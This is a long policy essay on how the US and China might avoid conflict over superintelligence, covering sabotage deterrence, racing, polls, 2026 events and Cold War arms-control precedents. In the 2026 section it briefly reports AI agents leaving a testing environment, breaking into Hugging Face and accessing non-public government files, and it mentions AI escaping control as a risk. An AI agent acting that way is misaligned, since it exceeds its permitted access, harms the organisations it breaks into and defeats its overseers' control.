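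Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, think MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their main points. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Another is that if leaders did believe it, each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage in reply is self-defence. But the state under attack will decide how to retaliate, and it is unlikely to see the sabotage as self-defence.

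Delaney and Wildeford criticised MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney has since estimated how events might unfold with the United States in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China makes such attacks and the United States does not back down, so a dangerous failure is not much less likely than success. Not all of those failures would become wars, since the United States might continue behind better defences.

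### Promising restraint and building resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, giving up both preventive sabotage and the influence that comes from threatening it. Neither would have to slow its AI development, but both would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate the other.

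The two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises, so the plan, which is written for the United States, has three other parts. The first is to gather the best possible intelligence about other countries' AI, and the second is to invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The third, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience. The US government would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure, strengthen cybersecurity, and prepare essential services to keep working after an attack or accident.

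He thinks this is safer partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. A discovery in biology would still need testing, and factories would still have to make any new weapon. No state would then face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. He thinks the more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist making a pathogen with AI's help or an AI system escaping control, and that threats against Chinese data centres would not prevent them.

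His other reason comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers had a second-strike capability. Mazarr wants to make a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM requires states to remain vulnerable and be ready to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also draws on the Cold War and recommends resilience. They aim to avoid disaster however the race goes, without trying to win it or slow it down.

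The case for resilience is weaker if AI improves abruptly. Mazarr accepts that a single major threshold could change how leaders behave, and that fear of such a threshold could be as dangerous as the threshold itself. He finds the current mood fairly calm. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. METR's finding about Anthropic does not show whether progress will be abrupt, because a doubling of pace could be part of a gradual improvement or the start of recursive self-improvement.

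The plan also encourages a state to learn as much as it can about its rival's AI while hiding its own. If both sides do this, they cannot both succeed. A dispersed and fortified data centre looks much the same whether its owner fears an attack or is preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intentions, while Mazarr recommends it as a precaution. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice and China followed MAIM, China might see America's precautions as a reason to attack sooner. States could reduce this danger by protecting data centres from destruction while letting outsiders see their location and size.

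### Racing on

Sarah Kreps argues for developing AGI quickly in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but cannot judge one another's capabilities or intentions. She compares it to 1945–1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI. AGI might then help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect its economy. States could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing these forecasts.

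Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, and thinks openly available models would give countries a shared technical baseline. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Racing could be very useful if it shortened a 30-year period of uncertainty, but if AGI is only a few years away, it would mainly reduce the time available for negotiation. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and racing makes hiding progress more tempting.

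Better information would also not solve Fearon's commitment problem, because the declining state in his model attacks even when it judges its rival correctly. Clearer evidence that a rival was six months from superintelligence could make an attack more likely.

In Washington, the argument for racing is usually about leadership. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Supporters can argue that nobody yet knows how to verify a treaty on superintelligence, so a country that slows down alone may hand the advantage to a less careful rival. A large lead would also give the leader time to test its systems and a stronger position in negotiations. Delaney writes that a government that preferred racing to MAIM would need to fortify its data centres, commit itself to severe retaliation against sabotage, and convince China's leaders that it did not plan to crush their country.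 The last is the hardest, because other states could not enforce such a promise after the race was won.

He compares racing with sharing by multiplying the chance of keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims by the value of the future that would follow. On the LessWrong author's estimates, an attempt to share is three times as likely as racing to avoid catastrophe, so racing is better only for a government that values a future it dominates more than three times as much as a shared one. If the attempt to share also carried a one-in-three risk of a ruinous war and racing carried none, that threshold would fall to twice as much. Racing probably does carry a risk of war, which would raise the threshold again.

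Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Kreps, thinks competition already makes AI less safe. Companies that once held back new models for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He thinks better testing methods explain only part of the change. The leading companies' policies also let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. A lead may not last, because companies are not ready to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models.

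Whether racing to superintelligence is in a state's own interest depends largely on how likely the state is to lose control of the AI it builds. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 0, winning alone is worth 10 and losing control costs 100. A state whose rival has stopped should then race only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in each state's own interest, and finds signs that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks can create conditions for cooperation. But if the rival will race anyway, a state that stops is still exposed to the rival's accidents and may also be subjugated, so it needs good reason to believe that the rival has stopped.

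A lead in AI can also provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports on a game in which players act as governments and companies in an AI race. Players whose governments seemed to be falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader. This is weak evidence of what real governments would do, because the players risk nothing real, but it shows that people given the role can find an attack reasonable. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends competing differently, with success measured by the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that manages risks well can come out ahead over time.

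### Signs that the peace is failing

Nobody has a tested method for predicting an attack on an AI project. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of factors that affect the risk. The signs below follow from the weaknesses of the three approaches, and each could have an innocent explanation.

| Observable sign | Why it is worrying | Possible innocent explanation |
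|---|---|---|
| A state moves AI data centres underground or onto military sites | It may be preparing to continue despite threats | Protection against terrorists or ordinary spies |
| Companies stop publishing test results or the scale of their training runs | Rivals have to guess and may assume the worst | Commercial secrecy |
| Unexplained damage to data centres or power lines becomes more common | Covert sabotage may have begun | Accidents, crime or poor maintenance |
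| Companies cut safety testing to match a rival's release | Competition is outweighing caution | Better testing methods |
| Officials name a date after which it will be too late to stop a rival | Leaders may think they have one last chance to act | A campaign for a larger budget |
| A government stops answering a hotline after an incident | Warnings no longer reach the other side | An unrelated diplomatic dispute |
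| Nuclear forces go on higher alert outside an ordinary crisis | A state may fear for its deterrent | A planned exercise |

Fortification alone is an ambiguous sign, because it is part of Mazarr's plan. It is more worrying when a state also shuts out foreign observers and stops answering questions. Governments could interpret all these signs more accurately if they started recording ordinary outages, testing times and alert levels now, while relations are relatively calm.

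## Making governments and publics aware of the risk

A government will give up a chance of winning the race only if its leaders think that winning could be a disaster even for the winner. Restraint also has drawbacks, such as slower growth, later medical discoveries and some risk that a rival cheats. Voters, or the people around the leader in a one-party state, have to accept these drawbacks. Each government also needs to know that the other is worried. If American leaders believed that Chinese leaders saw no danger, they would expect China to race and would have less reason to hold back.

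### Awareness of power and awareness of danger

A leader can come to believe that AI is powerful without believing that it is dangerous to its owner. That makes a race more likely. The earlier example of a state whose rival has stopped shows why. Racing paid only if the chance of losing control was below about 9%. If winning alone is worth W and losing control costs L, that threshold is

W / (W + L)

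In the example W was 10 and L was 100, so a leader who puts the chance at 20% holds back. Suppose advisers then persuade this leader that superintelligence would bring military dominance as well as wealth, and W rises to 50. The threshold is now 33%, so the leader races, although the leader's estimate of the danger has not changed. To reverse the decision, advisers would have to raise that estimate above 33%.

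President Trump's address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 roughly fits this pattern. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that many people expect AI to become bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. He also criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all".

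China's leaders may not be strongly convinced that superintelligence would be powerful or that it would be hard to control. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were less convinced than Americans of AGI's importance, and so found talk of losing control abstract. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said China was concentrating on applying AI in its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China is uninterested and thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power. If Sullivan is right, a campaign that convinced Beijing that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that it would be hard to control, could bring a second serious competitor into the race.

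### What Americans tell pollsters

Most of the evidence on public opinion is American. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* report the broadcasters' own surveys. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now, reports two more in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026).

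| Poll | Sample and date | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults; published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Views on the pace of AI and on competition | Most would slow AI, very few would stop it, and most want the US to develop it faster than China |
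| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, 19–20 February 2026 | Choices between opposing statements | More than 80% for human oversight of AI |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Under what conditions should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
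| Axios Harris | US public, 2025 | Should companies get AI right even if that is slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes? | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |

The Fox and CBS results look contradictory because the polls offered different choices. Fox made people choose between caution and staying ahead of China, and four in five chose caution. CBS let people choose both, and most did. The most likely explanation is that many Americans would like AI to slow down but don't want China to overtake them. If so, they should prefer a slowdown that binds both countries to one that binds only the United States. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. An older poll also suggests that the rivalry argument is weaker with voters than with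 officials. In September 2023, YouGov presented 1,118 Americans with five versions of the argument that it is better for the United States to have superintelligence than for China to have it, and Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that a majority rejected each version.

The institute's figures need more caution than the others. Its 2025 summary describes the 64% in two ways, once including people who would never allow superhuman AI and once apparently leaving them out. The institute also briefly explained the terms to respondents before asking for their views, so the answers depend partly on those explanations. This was probably unavoidable, since few people have a settled opinion on superintelligence. Wording matters in all six polls, because "careful" and "get it right" are attractive phrases that mention no drawbacks. A voter who prefers caution in the abstract might reconsider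 if it meant a smaller pension fund or a six-month Chinese lead. Opinion also differs by party. About three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

### Opinion in other countries

Few polls outside the United States cover superintelligence. The best-known international surveys cover AI in general, and they show a large gap in opinion between China and the West. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, reproduced in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of American and 36% of Dutch respondents. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country's population.

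The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, including India and several in Europe, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally both. Pew did not survey China or Russia. These results are weak evidence about support for a treaty, since someone who likes a translation app may still fear a system that nobody can control. But a campaign in China would start with a public that likes the technology, and people there may also hesitate to criticise national policy to a stranger.

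### Appeals from scientists and AI workers

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which appeared in October 2025 and is on the Future of Life Institute's website, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names initial signatories from across American politics, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

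On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories at the launch, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate in future, not a slowdown now.

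The letter is better evidence of alarm than the Statement, because its signatories see the systems before the public does and many would lose money if development slowed. But they also have a selfish reason to sign, since limits on the whole industry would stop competitors from overtaking them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. Governments are in much the same position, except that they have no regulator above them to ask for limits.

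### How the events of 2026 moved officials

The first shock was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could break into well-defended computer systems. Officials saw it as a cyberweapon that could threaten government databases, banks and hospitals. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing led the two governments to discuss an emergency channel for AI, in which Trump's officials had previously shown little interest. Sullivan said attitudes had changed within a few weeks.

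American officials then began to intervene in releases. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also entered computers without authorisation. OpenAI's agents left a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent had also accessed public and non-public files on an Australian government website in June. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Australian incident in New York on 23 September, while the UN Security Council was discussing AI nearby.

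At the UN Security Council meeting, which France had called, Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and Amodei wanted ways for states to check one another. The British foreign secretary replied that governments could not ignore such a warning from the people who build the technology. In his speech, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he promised more testing, more openness from companies and better defences, but no limit on development.

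The events of 2026 led governments to control access to some models and to talk to one another. Officials aware of AI's power could be expected to do both, since any government would restrict a weapon that foreigners could buy. Officials who feared losing control of AI would also want to know whether a company should train its next model.

Incidents can even strengthen the case for building faster. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council that AI had attacked his company, but that the company had also defended itself with AI. The company used a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. A listener could conclude that agents are hard to contain, or that a country needs the most capable and least restricted AI it can get.

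### Two governments that declined to slow down

The American refusal was explicit. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the rapid advance of AI was "not a reason to pause its further development". He accepted international dialogue but said it must not drift towards global governance. The day before, Trump had said that he would not "stifle growth" and that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

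China's position is more ambiguous. On 14 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry about calls from Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow AI. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that threat narratives, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for joint development and did not offer to slow down. At the Security Council, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported regulation and closer cooperation but also condemned major powers that sought "digital hegemony". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's attitude. The two do differ on governance, but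 China can support extensive governance without giving up any capability.

Russia prefers that each state decide on its own controls. According to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), its representative told the Security Council that dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) adds that the Russian mission feared Western states would use their numbers on the Council to entrench their lead in AI.

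### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement is the closest precedent for a public campaign against an arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York for disarmament. That November voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not.

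On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, so the film gave him a reason to keep his weapons as well as to avoid war. It seems to have done little to change other viewers' opinions on nuclear policy, which William Adams and colleagues surveyed before and after the broadcast.

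The movement didn't get its freeze. New American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast, despite large protests there. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. But Reagan's policy softened, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles.

Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the protesters. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives them much of the credit, arguing that public pressure pushed the administration into talks and made its language less warlike. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change to January 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. She attributes it mainly to Reagan's fear of nuclear war, which the film and a dangerous NATO exercise in November 1983 had increased. Others emphasise Gorbachev, or Reagan's much older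 dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement probably made it easier for a president who already wanted an agreement to seek one. It had much less influence on which weapons the United States built.

A campaign about superintelligence would start at a disadvantage to the nuclear freeze campaign of 1982, because it would have to convince people of the danger. In 1982 everyone already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The freeze campaign also asked both superpowers to stop, which gave it some protection from the charge of helping Moscow. *Pacing the Frontier* similarly asks for an international effort.

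### Where the public cannot organise

The Soviet government allowed official rallies against American missiles but persecuted independent campaigners. In 1982 a small group in Moscow began to call for trust between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the authorities confined one of its founders, Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. Public pressure could therefore influence only the American government. Critics of the nuclear freeze saw this as a reason to ignore it, and critics of an AI slowdown can make the same argument about China and Russia today.

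Soviet policy did respond to persuasion by Soviet scientists. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how scientists who knew Western colleagues brought ideas about arms control to their leaders. Gorbachev listened to several of them, and in 1985 he stopped nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. Evangelista argues that outsiders find it hard to reach the leaders of a centralised state, but that policy can change quickly once they do. Their influence also depends heavily on who is in power, since the same scientists had achieved less under earlier leaders.

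In China, senior scientists, security officials and the party leadership would need to be persuaded. There is some sign of concern among them. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Those risks could be hacking or loss of political control as easily as an AI that escapes its developers. Evidence from Chinese laboratories would probably convince such officials more than warnings from California.

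### Why people discount the warnings

The best-informed warnings come from companies that are still building the technology they warn about. In the CBS poll, people tended not to trust AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he said resulted from their own choices. Sceptics can add that describing a product as frightening also advertises it. Amodei promised the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but the company would persuade more people if it paused and lost customers as a result.

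Foreign governments suspect that a warning serves the interests of its author's country. Amodei's essay of 12 September called for a worldwide slowdown and for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips to keep the United States ahead. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The suspicion is mutual. The *Los Angeles Times* described a familiar pattern in which China says it is behind the United States and wins greater concessions as a result. Campaigners could reduce the suspicion by keeping requests for mutual restraint separate from requests for export controls, although a government may want both.

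It is also unclear whether concern affects votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. Large majorities opposed having one in their own community. But the economy and the state of democracy came first in the national exit poll by CBS News (2026). Earlier CBS polling linked opposition to data centres with worries about the environment and local resources. A politician can satisfy voters with these worries by moving a data centre to another county, which does not slow AI.

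Governments might agree to a treaty even if superintelligence never becomes the leading issue at an election. Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union although he had beaten an opponent who supported the nuclear freeze, and few Americans have ever voted mainly on arms control. But leaders do need to trust the evidence their rivals give them. Bengio proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, which would give American and Chinese officials the same facts to argue about. Officials would be more likely to believe results that their own specialists had reproduced. If officials in either capital respond to each new incident mainly by asking for a larger AI budget, they have recognized how powerful the technology is without understanding that it also endangers the country that owns it.

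## Building trust between nuclear-armed rivals

A government that accepts the danger of superintelligence may still build it because it expects its rival to build it. It will hold back only if it trusts its rival to hold back too. How much trust it needs depends on what a state could gain by cheating and how likely the other is to catch it.

### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. State A's payoffs are below, and State B's are the same with the roles reversed.

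| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 1 |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, A expects 4p from restraint and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, from racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever the value of p, so trusting B more gives A no reason to show restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because B reasons the same way and both race, getting 1 each when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

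Now suppose that each side has a 0.8 chance of catching the other's cheating in time, before the cheat's lead is too large to recover. The honest state then starts racing too, and both get 1. A state that cheats on an honest rival can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8. A's expected payoffs become:

- from restraint, 4p + 0.8(1 − p)
- from racing, 1.8p + (1 − p)

Restraint is better once p exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. For any probability of detection d above 0.25, A's trust must exceed (1 − d)/(3d) for restraint to be the better choice, and if d is 0.25 or less, it never is.

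If racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, and races only if it fears that the other will. Without verification, A expects 4p from restraint and 2p + 1 from racing, so trust above 50% is enough for A to choose restraint. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may settle for a hare if they doubt one another.

| Chance of catching cheating in time | Trust needed if racing alone pays 5 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 3 |
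|---|---|---|
| 0 | No level is enough | 50% |
| 25% | No level is enough | 33% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% | 7% |
| 90% | 4% | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real payoffs. The dispute is about which game the states are in. A leader who thinks that succeeding alone is worth 5, that losing control is worth −5, and that the chance of losing control is 20% would value racing alone at 3. At a 10% chance, the value is 4, the same as mutual restraint. This calculation leaves out that the danger should also lower the payoffs when the rival races. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who believes that is probably in the prisoner's dilemma.

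Trust alone can work only if both states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If Washington values racing alone at 5 and Beijing values it at 3, Beijing will expect the United States to race and will race too. Good verification makes this disagreement matter less. With an 80% chance of detection, the trust needed is almost the same in both games, so both governments could gain from restraint even if they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

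States that face the same choice repeatedly have another reason to hold back. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed how the prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation without much trust. If both sides would race forever once either cheated, then with the first set of payoffs neither gains by cheating as long as each round is worth at least a quarter as much as the one before. This reasoning suited nuclear arms control, because a superpower that hid a few missiles still faced the same rival a year later. But a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from later rounds. Repetition can therefore help with small agreements made early, but not much with the final step to superintelligence.

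### Costly signals

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival. The rival can't observe this preference directly, so the state has to reveal it through a costly signal, an act whose downsides it can accept but a state planning to cheat could not.

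Suppose American officials put the chance that China is trustworthy at 20%, and think a trustworthy China would make some gesture nine times in ten. If an untrustworthy China would make it just as often, seeing the gesture should leave the estimate at 20%. If an untrustworthy China would make it only three times in ten, the estimate should rise to 43%. If it would do so only one time in twenty, the estimate should rise to 82%.

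Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks. The Soviet Union acted without waiting for a treaty, and Western governments could watch the tanks leave.

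A gesture is good evidence of honest intentions only if a cheating state would lose more by making it than an honest state would. Paying for an expensive international conference is therefore very weak evidence, because a state preparing to race could afford one as easily as any other. Letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre is better evidence, because the owner would lose a great deal if it were hiding a forbidden project and little otherwise. But refusing inspectors is only weak evidence of bad intentions, since even an honest state may have military secrets in the building, and a weaker state may fear that inspectors will help its rival choose targets.

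### Small concessions in return for others

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a method that starts with concessions too small to endanger the state making them. The state announces each concession in advance, carries it out on schedule even if its rival has promised nothing, and invites a similar step in return. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger, and if the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates in proportion. The state keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout.

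On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bush and Gorbachev did not have to negotiate a text or wait for a legislature, but they also arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised.

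The method can also fail. When Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration kept testing and dismissed the Soviet pause as propaganda. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Osgood's method would fit some early steps on AI. A government could publish its rules for reporting AI incidents, or warn a rival before a military exercise that uses autonomous systems, and ask for the same in return. The method would not suit halting a leading AI project in the hope that a rival would follow, because Osgood wanted a state to make only concessions it could survive if the rival exploited them.

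### From the hotline to inspections

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It was a teleprinter, not a telephone, so that each side would have a written text and time to translate it. Both governments used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when the United States explained its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

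The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 were confidence-building measures, modest steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Under the agreement, each navy promised not to simulate attacks on the other's ships and to signal its intentions when manoeuvring nearby. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints, even when relations were otherwise very poor. The officers had a practical interest in the agreement because their own sailors were at risk.

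In September 1986, 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed to give at least 42 days' notice of military activities in Europe involving 13,000 or more troops, or 300 or more tanks. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the other state could not refuse, and send inspectors into the area within 36 hours. The Soviet Union had long treated such inspections as spying, but in August 1987 American officers watched an exercise near Minsk. That December, the Soviet Union accepted much more detailed inspections in the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

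The Stockholm agreement came 23 years after the hotline, and progress was not steady. Relations between the superpowers were fairly good for a time in the 1970s, but there was a severe crisis in 1983. The sequence doesn't show that each measure produced enough trust for the next. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 is a simpler explanation for the change on inspections, and the hotline followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders. But existing arrangements probably helped once leaders wanted an agreement, because officials already knew one another and had practised exchanging information.

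Some critics think trust-building measures are worse than useless, because signing an agreement could help a state hide its cheating. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the ban on biological weapons and then built a huge secret programme. This is a good reason to doubt promises that nobody can check, but a weaker objection to hotlines or rules for ships, because a state gives up almost no military power by adopting them.

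### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the real warhead totals could be higher.

The two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. When inspectors arrived at a base with deployed weapons, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile there, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The host opened it with its warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Because the host did not know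 in advance which missile they would choose, a false figure for any missile risked being discovered.

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. But inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Russia then postponed a meeting on the dispute, and in January 2023 the US government declared Russia in breach of the treaty.

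President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said that governments had signed earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Inspections are most useful when trust is low, but Putin's decision shows that a state can stop them over a dispute that has little to do with the weapons being inspected. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but could no longer say for certain.

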